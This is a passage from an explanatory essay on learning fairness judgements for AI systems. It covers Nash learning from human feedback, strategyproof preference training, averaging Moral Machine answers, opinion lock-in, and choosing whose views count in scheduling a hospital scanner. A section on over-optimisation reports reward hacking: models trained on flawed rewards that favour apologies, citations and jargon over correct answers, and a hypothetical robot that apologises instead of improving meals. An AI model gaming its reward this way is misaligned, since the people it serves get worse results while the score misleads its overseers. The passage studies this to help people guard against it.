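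Nash learning from human feedback looks for a model whose answers win at least half of comparisons against those of any rival. (It is named after the Nash equilibrium in game theory, not the Nash product.) Its distortion is about $\beta/2$, the best that any method can guarantee. With the five drinkers, it would serve cup 4 whether or not cup 1 was available. Distortion figures describe worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. Low distortion does not guarantee fairness, since cup 4 has the highest total but gives the two people with B's tastes their least favourite drink.

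### What comparisons cannot reveal

The problems so far come from people disagreeing with each other. Flanigan and Si show that comparisons can also miss what a single person thinks. She may have views about the whole pattern of decisions, which she can't express by answering a question about one decision.

In their smallest example, a rule has to allocate two equally valuable goods, one at a time, between two people, $a$ and $b$. An egalitarian wants each of them to get one, so she would give the first good to $a$ if $b$ is going to get the second, and to $b$ if $a$ is. If someone asks her only who should get the first good, she doesn't know who will get the second, so her egalitarianism gives her no reason to prefer either answer. The same is true if someone asks her only about the second good.

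Suppose she also thinks, much less strongly, that $a$ is slightly needier. This is enough to break the tie, so she says $a$ both times. A system that learns from her answers gives both goods to $a$, the outcome she most wanted to avoid. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority balances out like this in every comparison, the person's answers look the same as those of someone who doesn't have it, apart from the amount of noise, so more answers won't reveal it even if the designer suspects it is there.

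The same mistake could easily happen with a family's kitchen robot. If the robot learned only from separate questions about Monday's dinner and Tuesday's dinner, it could miss people's concern for how each person fares over the whole week. The designer can avoid this by asking about the week's dinners together, as Gates and colleagues did with their combined totals.

Forced choices also fail to record hesitation. Flanigan and Si distinguish indifference, where a person sees no strong reason for either option, from conflict, where she sees strong reasons for both. Someone who has to choose between saving her mother and saving 1,000 strangers is conflicted, and a survey that offers only those two answers may record an almost arbitrary one. In simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences accurately. Flanigan and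 Si also recommend asking people what their priorities are and using the answers to interpret their choices. This would help with the two goods, but as Baderin points out, people's stated principles are often vague or inconsistent with their choices.

### Asking a language model instead

Asking a language model what people would consider fair may not replace surveys, because a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing can still make different choices from people. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested four models from 2024 on the division problems that Herreiner and Puppe had given to students. Unlike the students, the models rarely minimised inequality, and more often produced distributions in which nobody preferred another person's bundle.

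But when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose from a list of distributions instead of constructing their own, they consistently preferred the equal ones. The same model could therefore give designers different principles depending on whether they ask it to construct a distribution or choose one. It's also doubtful that a model should copy the students when their equal distributions leave everyone worse off.

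Dickerson and colleagues gave models the 28 comparisons between patients that Freedman and colleagues' 289 participants had answered. The participants generally gave age more importance than drinking, but they didn't follow a fixed ranking of features. They made exceptions, for instance when the younger patient both drank heavily and had had cancer. Many of the models gave drinking the most importance, and several based every choice on one feature. Two DeepSeek models always favoured the younger patient.

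The most recent of these comparisons, *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), tested models on questions that 150 people had answered about dividing ten items of treasure among four pirates. Each person took the part of one pirate and said whether their share was acceptable or whether they would rather swap with someone else. The models' answers matched those of the corresponding people between 55% and 67% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra's matched 61% of the time, less often than those of Phi-4-14B, a much smaller model that had the highest rate. Models and people agreed most when shares were very large or very small, which is also when people agreed most with each other.

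The models were generally stricter than people. People who saw only their own share accepted 80% of the allocations that met one of three standard guarantees about the size of a share, while GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 33%. When a swap that would benefit both sides was possible, the models made one in more than 80% of cases, compared with fewer than half for people. But a substantial fraction of people also made swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, which most models never did.

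Like the players in the investment game, these pirates had a stake in the outcome, so their answers don't show what people would want from an impartial decision-maker. But the answers suggest that a model would be bad at predicting which decisions the affected people would accept. If it negotiated for them, it might turn down shares they would have been happy with.

Further training on people's answers helps somewhat. Dickerson and colleagues trained four models on 30 kidney decisions from each of 132 people, then tested them on ten more decisions from each person. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree trained only on those answers. When people could also choose to flip a coin, the trained models began to recommend coin flips, but more than 60% of these were in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than 75%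 of the cases where the person had wanted to flip.

Han and colleagues had less success with their treasure questions. One model improved on some of them mainly by giving the most common human answer, without learning to tell fair shares from unfair ones. Another became much worse on the questions about swapping. The researchers suspect that the available datasets are too small. A system that learns to give the most common answer can also score well on accuracy while hiding disagreement. If people split 53 to 47 between two kidney patients, it recommends the first every time, and a designer who relied on it would not find out that nearly half wanted the second.

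## What goes wrong when the judgement becomes the objective?

Suppose a designer has accurately recorded people's judgements about how to share drinks, including their disagreements, and programs the robot to choose whatever those judgements rate as fairest. The robot will have to choose from menus that nobody judged. Guests will find out that their answers affect what they drink, and the robot's choices may change what people later consider fair. In any of these situations, a judgement that was harmless in a survey can do damage, because the robot has no other objective to weigh against it.

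### Menus that nobody judged

A robot that has learned pure maximin gives two people 5 each when it could have given them 4 and 80. The drinks experiment couldn't have warned its designer, because its totals never exceeded 16. Among whole-number drinks in that range, anyone whose inequality-aversion parameter $\alpha$ is above about 4.5 chooses exactly as a strict follower of leximin would. So more tables of the same kind would never distinguish a person with an $\alpha$ of 5 from one who would protect the worst-off at any price. (This threshold comes from calculation, as do the later figures for drinks and for invented plans and groups.)

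The difference matters in large groups. Suppose a system serves a million and one people and can carry out one of three plans.

| Plan | One person gets | Each of the million others gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 4 | 76 | 76,000,004 |
| Small sacrifice | 5 | 75 | 75,000,005 |
| Equal shares | 5 | 5 | 5,000,005 |

Maximin ranks the small sacrifice above the largest total. The sacrifice takes one unit from each of a million people to spare one person a loss of one unit, so the total falls by 999,999. This choice isn't obviously wrong. Each of the million gives up just over 1% of what they could have had, and a person with an $\alpha$ of 5 would choose the same way. But if the small sacrifice is unavailable, maximin also ranks equal shares above the largest total. The million then lose 71 units each so that one person can gain one. Only someone with an $\alpha$ above about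 63 would agree, and a person's choice of drinks couldn't show that their $\alpha$ was that high.

The formula from Gates and colleagues would also fail when someone can lose, a case in which they expect people to behave differently. For example, one drink could leave the worst-off guest at −1 and another at −4. Dividing by the highest score, −1, turns these into 1 and 4, so the formula favours the drink that is worse for the worst-off. Gates and colleagues did not design it for losses, and an engineer could easily fix it, but testing it on the original drinks would not reveal the problem.

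The best remedy is to run the extreme comparisons that Gates and colleagues propose, then make them gradually less extreme. Someone might favour equality until the possible gain to the group passes a threshold, then follow the sum rule, and this experiment would find that threshold. It would still cover only the cases that the experimenters included, so the robot should also check for menus outside those cases and leave those choices to a person.

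### One dinner at a time

A robot that learned maximin from single drinks serves cup 2 every time. After two rounds, the worse-off guest has 10, whereas cup 3 followed by cup 4 would have given both guests at least 13. The loss is modest, and Gates and colleagues point out that serving cup 2 twice ties for second best by the maximin standard. But the loss grows with time. After 14 rounds of cup 2, guest A has 70 and guest B has 112. Eight servings of cup 3 and six of cup 4 would have given them 104 and 100.

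The sum rule doesn't have this problem, because choosing the largest total in every round also produces the largest total overall. A rule that depends on how the total is divided has to be applied over a specified period. Gates and colleagues discuss theoretical work by Freeman, Zahedi and Conitzer (2017), who maximise the product of people's utilities across all rounds. With two rounds of drinks, this also leads to cup 3 and cup 4.

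Balancing drinks over a longer period also causes problems. If A checks out after the first round, she has had only cup 3, and the robot can't make it up to her. If B comes home after a month away and is 100 units behind A, a robot that applies maximin to running totals will serve his favourite, cup 3, on each of the next 14 evenings. Participants in the drinks experiment balanced two or three drinks served to guests who were both present, so their answers don't show whether B's absence gives him a claim to two weeks of his favourite drink.

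### Guests who misreport

A guest who knows the rule can get a better drink by lying. Under maximin, B gets cup 3 instead of cup 2 if he rates cup 2 at 3 instead of 8. The lowest ratings for the four cups are then 3, 3, 4 and 2, so the robot serves cup 3, which is worth 11 to him. Under the sum rule, A gets cup 4 by rating it 14 instead of 12, which raises cup 4's reported total to 16, above cup 3's 15. A gains eight units from this lie, and B loses nine.

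If both guests lie, they can both end up worse off. Suppose the rule is maximin, B rates cup 2 at 2, and A rates cup 3 at 2 to avoid it. The lowest ratings for the four cups become 3, 2, 2 and 2, so the robot serves cup 1, which both guests like less than cup 2.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study the same problem in preference training. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. They prove that neither MaxMin-RLHF, the maximin method described earlier, nor a recent method that maximises the sum is strategyproof. In their example, two people care about different features. One action provides 0.5 units of each feature, and another provides 0.75 units of the first and none of the second. If both people report honestly, the balanced action is chosen. But if the person who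 cares about the first feature pretends to dislike the second just as strongly, the balanced action's reported total falls from 1 to 0.5, below the other action's 0.75, and she gets the action she prefers. In the worst case, one person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for everyone by exaggerating her view of a feature that nobody really cares about.

Any method that fully protects against such reports, called a strategyproof method, can end up achieving no more than $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction among $k$ people, which is a tenth if there are ten people. Kleine Buening and colleagues derive this from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. In the form they use, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Average satisfaction is low under the first kind of rule if everyone else disagrees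 with that voter, and under the second if nobody likes either option.

They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much weight each person gives to each feature, and how uncertain each estimate is. It then takes the median weight for each feature and chooses the action that does best if the true medians are as unfavourable as the data allow. Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration. If three people give a feature weights of 2, 3 and 10, the average is 5 and the median is 3. If the third person claims a weight of 100, the average rises to 35 but the median is still 3. The limit on what a person can gain by lying roughly halves when the number of questions she answers quadruples.

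The guarantee requires a system that can adjust each feature of its actions independently, and a manager with four fixed cups can't do that. Taking the median can also erase what matters most to one person. If two family members give no weight to avoiding peanuts and the third, who is allergic, gives it a weight of 10, the median weight is zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove their results mathematically but do not test the method on real people, so it's hard to say how much people would lie or how well the method would work if they did.

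People with no stake have little reason to lie about what is fair, so a designer can learn the welfare rule from them. But she still needs the guests to say how much they like each drink. Guests who expect to live with a robot for years also have a reason to misstate their views about fairness. If B notices that the sum rule usually favours him, he may tell the designer that he thinks it is fair.

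### An average of everybody

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018) proposed a way to turn answers from the Moral Machine survey into a rule for self-driving cars. Their method describes each possible outcome of a crash by a list of features, such as how many passengers or elderly pedestrians it would kill. It then finds the feature weights that best explain each participant's choices and averages them across participants. The car uses these averages to score each outcome and chooses the one with the highest score.

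*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines whether averaging gives each person an equal say, as it seems to. It uses a simple model with a majority and a minority, where everyone in a group has the same weights. If we picture each group's weights as an arrow, and the cases are spread evenly over all directions, the angle between the arrows shows how often the groups disagree. At 90 degrees they disagree about half of all pairs of outcomes, and at 180 degrees about every pair.

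Feffer and colleagues found that the minority wins less than its share of the disputed cases even if everyone is honest, and that it wins fewer of them as the groups move further apart. The geometry implies that a minority of 30% wins 26% of disputes when the arrows are 90 degrees apart, because the average points about 23 degrees away from the majority's arrow. At 150 degrees, the minority wins about 13%. If the groups are exactly opposed, the average points the same way as the majority's arrow, and the minority never wins.

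The majority can do even better by lying. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average matches what it wants. In the 90-degree example, the majority has to tilt its reported arrow by about 25 degrees to cut the minority's share of disputes from 26% to zero. The minority can't improve on this by changing its own report. This is a pure-strategy equilibrium, in which each group makes one definite report and neither can gain by changing its report alone. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any such equilibrium. If the groups are similar in size and nearly opposed, there may be no such equilibrium, and each group always has a reason to change its report again. Feffer and colleagues also argue informally that group members need not coordinate, as long as they know the sizes of the groups and the direction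 of the average.

Feffer and colleagues consider three alternatives. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie in their model, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. The median proposed by Kleine Buening and colleagues can have the same drawback. Another option is to draw one person at random and use her weights. Nobody gains by lying, and a minority of 30% has a 30% chance of getting its way, but a single draw could determine how every car behaves. Feffer and colleagues also recommend letting people debate their differences, because no formula will reconcile conflicting values by itself.

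Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, propose using the angular mean for rules that a system will apply repeatedly. It minimises the squared angles between the chosen arrow and everyone's arrows, whereas the ordinary average minimises the squared distances. With two groups, the angular mean divides the angle between them in proportion to their sizes, so if both groups report honestly, a minority of 30% wins 30% of disputes however far apart the groups are. False reports can still change the result. In the 90-degree example, if the minority keeps reporting honestly, the majority can win every dispute by tilting its report about 39 degrees.

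Baharav and colleagues prove that, for any number of groups, the angular mean agrees with each group on at least that group's share of all comparisons in the long run, again if the cases are spread evenly. No fixed set of weights can guarantee this within every batch of decisions, but the shortfall shrinks as batches get larger. Proportional Sequential Borda can guarantee it within every batch, up to rounding. It repeatedly picks the option with the most support, then reduces each voter's influence according to how much she contributed to that choice. But the weight on a feature such as age may then change from one decision to the next, which makes the rule harder to explain to a patient.

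How much this matters depends on how much people disagree. Baharav and colleagues tested five methods on data from the Moral Machine, a kidney survey and the food donation charity. People's weights were similar enough that the methods did about equally well. In the kidney data, which covers 404 people, the person who agreed least with the results still agreed with about a third of the comparisons under every method. When Baharav and colleagues kept only the two features that divided people most, that figure fell to below 0.1% for the ordinary average, about 0.8% for the angular mean and 19% for Proportional Sequential Borda. (These percentages divide the paper's scores by the number of people.) Proportionality protects large minorities much better than it protects individuals with unusual views. The angular mean guarantees one person in 404 agreement with only about 0.25% of comparisons,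 so it met its guarantee while overruling somebody more than 99% of the time.

### A score that rises while quality falls

A system's learned model of what people judge to be fair is always imperfect. The errors may not matter when the system chooses between a few ordinary options. But if it searches a very large number of options for the highest score, it will tend to find ones that the model overrates.

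*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the problem with three possible answers to a question. Before training, a model gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability to people is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned score is 60% true acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature, which is 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others. The scores are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest score. The learned score still looks good in ordinary use because it ranks the two common answers correctly.

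Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The standard formula multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is its score and a smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation. Average acceptability is 0.74 before training. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it rises to about 0.82, because the model gives the first answer more often. With $\lambda = 0.02$ the model gives the third answer 86% of the time, and acceptability falls to about 0.47. The learned score rises throughout, so a designer who watched only the score would think the training was still helping.

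This pattern also appears in real training. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2023) in which the learned score kept improving while a more reliable score peaked and then declined. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model on legal questions with an imperfect reward. On 320 test questions, the model went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on only four. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

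*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model, the part of the system that predicts human ratings, that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Similarly, if people rate a household robot's unequal dinners more generously when it apologises, a robot trained on those ratings may learn to apologise instead of cooking something better for the child. It could also learn to call its choices "fair" and "balanced", as participants in the drinks experiment did.

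Not every error leads to a decline in quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a learned score is too high by the same amount for every answer, it still ranks the answers correctly, and optimising it does no harm. The effect of other errors depends on whether they favour the answers that optimisation makes more common, and quality may rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. With several groups, however, a constant error in one group's scores can change what maximin selects, as the MaxMin-RLHF example showed.

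Engineers have several partial remedies. They can stop training early or limit how far the model moves from its original behaviour. They can also collect new ratings as the model changes, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining only slows the problem and helps less each time. Finally, they can treat the learned score as uncertain and look for actions that do reasonably well under many plausible versions of it. This last approach seems to suit fairness judgements best, because people's answers are compatible with a range of rules. A robot that considered every $\alpha$ between 2 and 100 would at least detect that the case for equal shares among a million and one people depends on an extreme value.

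### Teaching people the robot's view of fairness

A robot that keeps following a survey from 2026 will fall out of date as people's views change. Repeating the survey would pick up those changes, but by then the robot may have influenced people's answers. Children whose dinners have always been divided by the maximin rule may say the rule is fair because they are used to it.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this feedback between people and a language model. Each user keeps receiving new evidence about a question and also consults the model, which learns from all the users' opinions. Users treat the model as an independent source, although its answers partly repeat their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The model then learns from these strengthened opinions and repeats them.

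Suppose there are $N-1$ users, the model gives each user's stated confidence a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each user gives the model's a weight of $\lambda_2$. In one round trip, old opinions are multiplied by

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 .$$

If this number is at most 1, new evidence eventually outweighs old opinions and everyone's beliefs approach the truth. If it is above 1, old opinions grow faster than new evidence can correct them, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group fails to converge on the truth. With 100 users, the number exceeds 1 when both weights are slightly above 0.1. A family of four reaches the threshold only when both weights are 0.5. This makes a widely used model look far more dangerous than a single household's robot, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows.

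The evidence for the theory is mixed. Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with a language model, gave them opinions from an online debating forum, and had them consult an authority that summarised the group's views. Opinions became more alike and more confident. But the researchers had set how much the simulated people trusted the authority, so the simulation mostly shows how the loop would work if people behaved that way. They also studied WildChat, a dataset of real conversations, and found that the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower after new versions of GPT came out. In some cases, though, variety increased over time, perhaps because people had found more uses for the models. New versions may also change what people use a chatbot for, which could reduce variety without changing anyone's beliefs.

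Mixed evidence about recommendation systems, an older technology, is another reason for caution. Many people have claimed that these systems trap users in echo chambers. Qiu and colleagues report experiments that support this claim, but also studies that found the opposite and reviews that reached no definite conclusion. They add that fact-checking and abilities that models acquire independently of people may work against lock-in, but leave open how strongly.

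Fact-checking won't help much with fairness, because nobody can look up whether cup 2 is fair. People do get some independent evidence when a decision hurts them or someone they know. A designer can use this by surveying people who haven't used the system, or by asking users to judge a case before they see the robot's choice. She can also keep the earlier surveys and look for opinions that have disappeared. According to Qiu and colleagues, giving each household a robot with its own learned views only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones.

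### Would experts or a weaker use do better?

If philosophers gave the robot maximin without consulting anyone, it would also choose 5 and 5 over 4 and 80. They would still have to decide whether the rule applies to one dinner or to a month of dinners. But they could check their formula against extreme cases before anybody used it, which is harder to do with a rule that exists only as a pattern in people's answers.

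Guests can lie to the experts' robot just as easily, because applying any welfare rule requires information about what they want. An expert rule also doesn't fully prevent over-optimisation. Experts can write the rule down exactly, but the robot must still estimate people's utilities, and when it searches for the highest total, it tends to choose actions whose benefits it has overestimated. Averaging is less of a problem if the experts agree on a rule. Lock-in could be worse, because a small group's views would shape what everyone else becomes used to.

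Using a judgement only as evidence removes the most extreme failures. A designer who treats maximin as one reason among others can overrule it when it would leave a million people each 71 units worse off. She can also notice that cup 2 has been served 14 times in a row, and she can read a minority's views separately instead of averaging them with everyone else's.

Constraints have similar problems. A floor of 5 rules out 4 and 80, just as maximin does, and if it applies to each drink separately, it also rules out serving cup 3 and cup 4 in turn. A floor also gives guests a new reason to lie. If the robot applies the sum rule to the options that meet a floor of 3, it serves cup 3. But if A claims that cup 3 is worth only 2 to her, the floor excludes it and she gets cup 2 instead. A learned constraint can also be over-optimised, because a system that maximises something else within it will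 tend to choose harmful actions that the constraint fails to exclude.

The number of options matters as much as how the judgement is used. A manager with four cups can't do much damage with a slightly wrong score, but a language model choosing among all possible answers can pick one that scores well only because of an error no survey would have revealed. Calling the judgement "evidence" makes little difference if the system just adds it to a larger score and maximises that. Somebody also needs to be able to look at the action the system selects and refuse it.

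## Whose judgements should count?

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to schedule its only MRI scanner. The hospital wants the system to follow people's judgements of fairness, and it wants somebody to be able to review and reject a schedule. Patients, doctors, taxpayers and the software company may all have views about what schedule is fair, so the hospital has to decide whose to use.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides this decision into three. The designer has to choose whose views count (standing), how to find out what those people think (measurement), and how to combine their views into a single one that the system can act on (aggregation).

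Baum argues that a designer can't avoid ethical choices by building a system that does whatever society considers right, because society has no single view. The result depends on whose views count, how they are measured and how they are combined. The designer can't hand these choices to the public either, because before she can hold a vote on who should have a say, she has to decide who can vote in it. Women in the United States, for example, first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

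### Choices that come before any public view

If the scheduling system learns from the staff who book appointments, the staff have standing but the patients don't, even if the designer didn't think of it that way. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to drive. Driving faster saves the passengers time but exposes everyone else to more exhaust. He cites a study in which the energy efficiency of self-driving cars varied by 13% depending on how they were programmed, a large difference across all the world's cars.

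Some people with a lot at stake can't easily take part. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15 and normally can't vote in elections. The scanner will also serve people who are healthy today but will fall ill next year. Somebody could speak for these groups, but the designer would have to choose who. Baum adds that some AI systems may one day deserve standing too. If every copy of such a system had a vote, the copies could easily outnumber the humans.

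The way a designer measures people's judgements can change the result even when only one person is consulted. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. Her car would learn to speed if it watched her drive, but to save energy if it gave her a questionnaire. Similarly, hospital staff may say that the most urgent patient should come first, but give the next free appointment to whoever telephones most often. A system trained on their past bookings would learn to favour frequent callers.

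Different methods can give very different results. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future benefits, with estimates ranging from −6% to infinity. At −6%, people value a later benefit more than an earlier one, and at infinity they give later benefits no value. Some of this variation comes from what people were valuing, but much of it seems to come from how researchers asked. Depending on which estimate the designer used, the system might give high priority to screening that prevents illness in ten years, or never schedule it.

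People's judgements also get combined when nobody plans how. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from everyone who wrote to it on Twitter, so the people who wrote most had the most influence, and they taught it to be obscene. Giving each person one vote might have prevented this. But equal votes also count a mild preference as much as a desperate one, and a patient in severe pain might reasonably object.

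Baum concludes that the case for following society's views is weak, because following them reduces how much designers impose their own views but can't eliminate it. He may underestimate the reduction. A designer who publishes her choices about whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them still leaves the scanning policy open, whereas one who builds in her favourite welfare rule also decides the policy. But he is right that she can't avoid such choices by following a principle instead, since even with the sum rule she has to decide whose utilities to add and how to measure them.

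### Who has a claim on the scanner?

Patients have the most at stake, and they know what waiting is like. But a patient who knows her place in the queue has a reason to favour rules that move her up. The hospital could ask people to choose a policy before they know how urgent their own case will be, much as Weidinger and colleagues hid people's positions in the tree game. It would also have to find the people affected, some of whom are not on the waiting list because their doctors expect a long wait and don't refer them.

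In many countries, members of the public help pay for the scanner, and they might need it one day. Most have no appointment to protect, so they are closer to impartial. However, they may know little about what a delay does to someone with a rare disease, and they can easily outvote the few people who have it. The hospital must also decide whether "the public" means the town or the whole country, and views about acceptable inequality vary from place to place.

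The system's users are the doctors and booking staff who work with it every day. They know far more about the cases than the public does. The developer can also record their choices at almost no cost, so a system will probably learn from those choices even if nobody has decided that it should. But each doctor has a duty to her own patients and may describe their cases as more urgent than they are.

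Experts can answer some questions that nobody else can. A radiologist can estimate how much a tumour is likely to grow in two weeks, but she can't work out from her training whether sparing one patient the risk of that growth matters more than sparing ten others two weeks of back pain. Moral philosophers have thought more about that comparison, but they disagree too.

The developer knows best how the system might fail, and it sets the defaults even if no one asks it to, but it also wants to sell the system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2004 that the programmers of a powerful AI "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". Baum quotes this line to illustrate one reason for following society's views, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them.

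The hospital can consult all of these groups, because each can answer a different question. Patients can report how a delay affects them, and radiologists can estimate the medical risks. The developer can say which decisions the system makes unreliably. People who don't know their own place in the queue can judge how to trade one patient's benefit against another's. Dividing the questions this way prevents some mistakes, such as using a majority vote to estimate how fast tumours grow. But the people who judge the trade-offs will still disagree.

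### A rule for choosing the rule

Suppose the hospital decides that 100 people's judgements should count, and asks them to rank three ways of scheduling the scanner. It could scan urgent cases first, scan whoever has waited longest first, or group similar scans to fit in as many patients as possible. The numbers are invented.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
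| 40 | Urgent first | Longest wait first | Most scans |
| 35 | Most scans | Longest wait first | Urgent first |
| 25 | Longest wait first | Most scans | Urgent first |

If the schedule with the most first choices wins, the hospital uses "urgent first". If the hospital instead drops the schedule with the fewest first choices and holds a second round between the other two, "most scans" wins by 60 to 40. Under the Borda count, which combined the rankings in the food charity's system, "longest wait first" wins with 125 points, against 95 for "most scans" and 80 for "urgent first".

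The hospital could let the same 100 people vote on which method to use. If each person supports the method that leads to the schedule she likes, they will split over the methods exactly as they split over the schedules. Whether the hospital counts this second vote by first choices, by the two-round method or by the Borda count, the method it uses will win. Somebody must therefore decide how to count the second vote before it can settle which method to use.

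Asking whose judgements should count leads to what philosophers call a regress, in which every answer raises another question of the same kind. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers letting people vote on the principles that govern AI. He likes the idea because a vote can show that people have actively endorsed a principle. But he notes that disagreement about how to vote and whom to represent raises "the prospect of regress".

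People may disagree less about methods if they can't predict the results. The hospital could ask people to choose a method before it proposes any schedules, and tell them it will use that method for hundreds of later decisions about beds, operating theatres and staff. Someone in the group of 40 might then prefer a method that rarely leads to her last choice. This is a good reason to choose the method early, but it won't persuade people who expect to be in the minority on most questions, because they will always have a reason to oppose a method that lets the majority win every time.

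### Compromise between theories, and unanimous agreement

Another proposal is to compromise between moral theories instead of between people. In a moral parliament, each theory gets seats in proportion to how likely it is to be true. The hospital might give utilitarianism 50 seats, a theory that favours the worst-off 30, and a theory that rewards patience in the queue 20. This would make it harder for the hospital to follow any one theory to an extreme.

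But somebody has to decide how many seats each theory gets. Gabriel points out that a person who uses this method must still convince others who assign different, equally reasonable probabilities to the theories. The parliament is a way for one person to deal with her own uncertainty. If the hospital sets the number of seats by averaging everyone's probabilities, it has again chosen an aggregation method.

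The regress would stop if everybody accepted the same procedure. If all 100 people agree to settle ties by drawing lots, none of them can complain that the method was forced on them. However, requiring everyone's agreement gives each person a veto, which makes it very important what happens when people don't agree. If the hospital keeps its current schedule until everyone agrees on another, the people who benefit from that schedule can keep it by refusing to agree.

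The hospital could ask what people would agree to behind a veil of ignorance, since nobody can veto a hypothetical agreement. But Harsanyi and Rawls answered this question differently, and the hospital can't settle their dispute by asking what people would say about it behind another veil.

### An equal share for everyone

Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, try to give people equal influence without first deciding which outcomes are best. They study a system that repeatedly chooses one of several options, each of which affects everyone. With $N$ people, each person controls $1/N$ of the probability, and she can spend her share only on her favourite option. If $y_{i,k}$ is the probability that person $i$ gives to option $k$, then the system chooses option $k$ with probability

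$$p_k=\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_{i,k}, \qquad \sum_k y_{i,k}=\frac{1}{N}, \qquad y_{i,k}=0 \text{ unless } k \text{ is a favourite of } i .$$

In the drinks example, guest A's favourite is cup 4 and guest B's is cup 3, so the manager tosses a coin to choose between cups 3 and 4 and never serves cup 2. The hospital would take urgent cases first on 40% of days, fit in as many scans as possible on 35%, and order patients by waiting time on 25%.

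Caiata and colleagues prove that equal influence can conflict with both equality and the sum rule. In one of their examples, two people get 1 from the first option and 0 from the second, while a third person gets the reverse. The sum rule always chooses the first option. Equality requires choosing each option half the time, so that all three people get the same average reward. Equal influence requires choosing the first option two thirds of the time, because two of the three people favour it.

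Equal influence seems to reduce the total reward only slightly in their simulations. Across 7,776 cases, it achieved 97% of the largest possible total on average, and people's rewards were nearly as equal as they could be. But policies that followed the sum rule scored only 0.78 out of 1 for equal influence, and those that followed the Nash product scored 0.82. The simulated rewards were clustered around the middle of the scale, though, so few people had much to lose when somebody else's favourite came up. In a test with real people's rankings of four options, to which Caiata and colleagues attached fixed rewards, equal influence achieved 90% of the largest total.

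It can do much worse. In another of their examples, one person gets 1 from the first option and 0.99 from the second, and the other gets 0 and 1. Equal influence gives each option half the turns. Compared with always choosing the second option, the first person gains 0.005 on average and the second loses 0.5, so the total is about 75% of what it could be. (The last three figures are calculated from the example.)

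Caiata and colleagues answer that such a loss is "not a defect", because having a say matters separately from what people get. They describe two children in a car. One always sits in her second-favourite seat, while the other alternates between the front seat, which both like best, and the seat both like least. They may enjoy the rides equally over time, but the first child never gets to sit in the front.

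This is convincing for car seats but less so for a scanner, where giving a turn to someone who hardly cares may mean that a doctor misses someone else's tumour. That person might want to give up her turn, but the rule doesn't let her use her share on a second choice. For a patient with a suspected spinal injury, getting a scan would depend on arriving on a day for urgent cases.

Equal influence also stops the regress only by assuming an answer, since the designer has already decided that these $N$ people have standing, that they count equally and that only their favourites matter. Equality is still a sensible starting point, because anyone who wants more than an equal share ought to explain why, but it doesn't settle who belongs in the group.

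In practice, people stop the regress by relying on institutions they already have. A hospital has a board, laws to follow and some way for patients to complain, and most people accept these without deriving them from anything. Such a starting point can be badly unfair, as it was when only men could vote. The people already included can improve it, but those left out have to wait for them to do so. So if a hospital can't prove its first procedure is right, patients with no say in the policy especially need a way to challenge it later.

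### Principles that people can share for different reasons

Gabriel thinks that designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can all endorse, rather than for the true moral theory. Even if someone found the true theory, they couldn't convince everyone who reasonably disagrees, and building it into a powerful system would impose it on those people. Rawls called the kind of agreement Gabriel proposes an overlapping consensus. People can endorse the principles for different reasons, and they only have to agree about a limited subject, such as how an AI system should behave.

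Human rights are his main example. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, some because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and some because they think rights promote welfare. All of them could agree that the hospital must not move a patient down the list because of her religion.

Principles with wide support often give little guidance, as Gabriel acknowledges. Rights against being harmed are widely accepted but rule out only some actions, while rights to goods such as healthcare would guide a system further but have less support. Even a right to healthcare doesn't settle whom the hospital should scan first. Gabriel also discusses a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the documents gave these words different meanings. The largest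 share came from companies, and few came from Africa, Central Asia or South and Central America.

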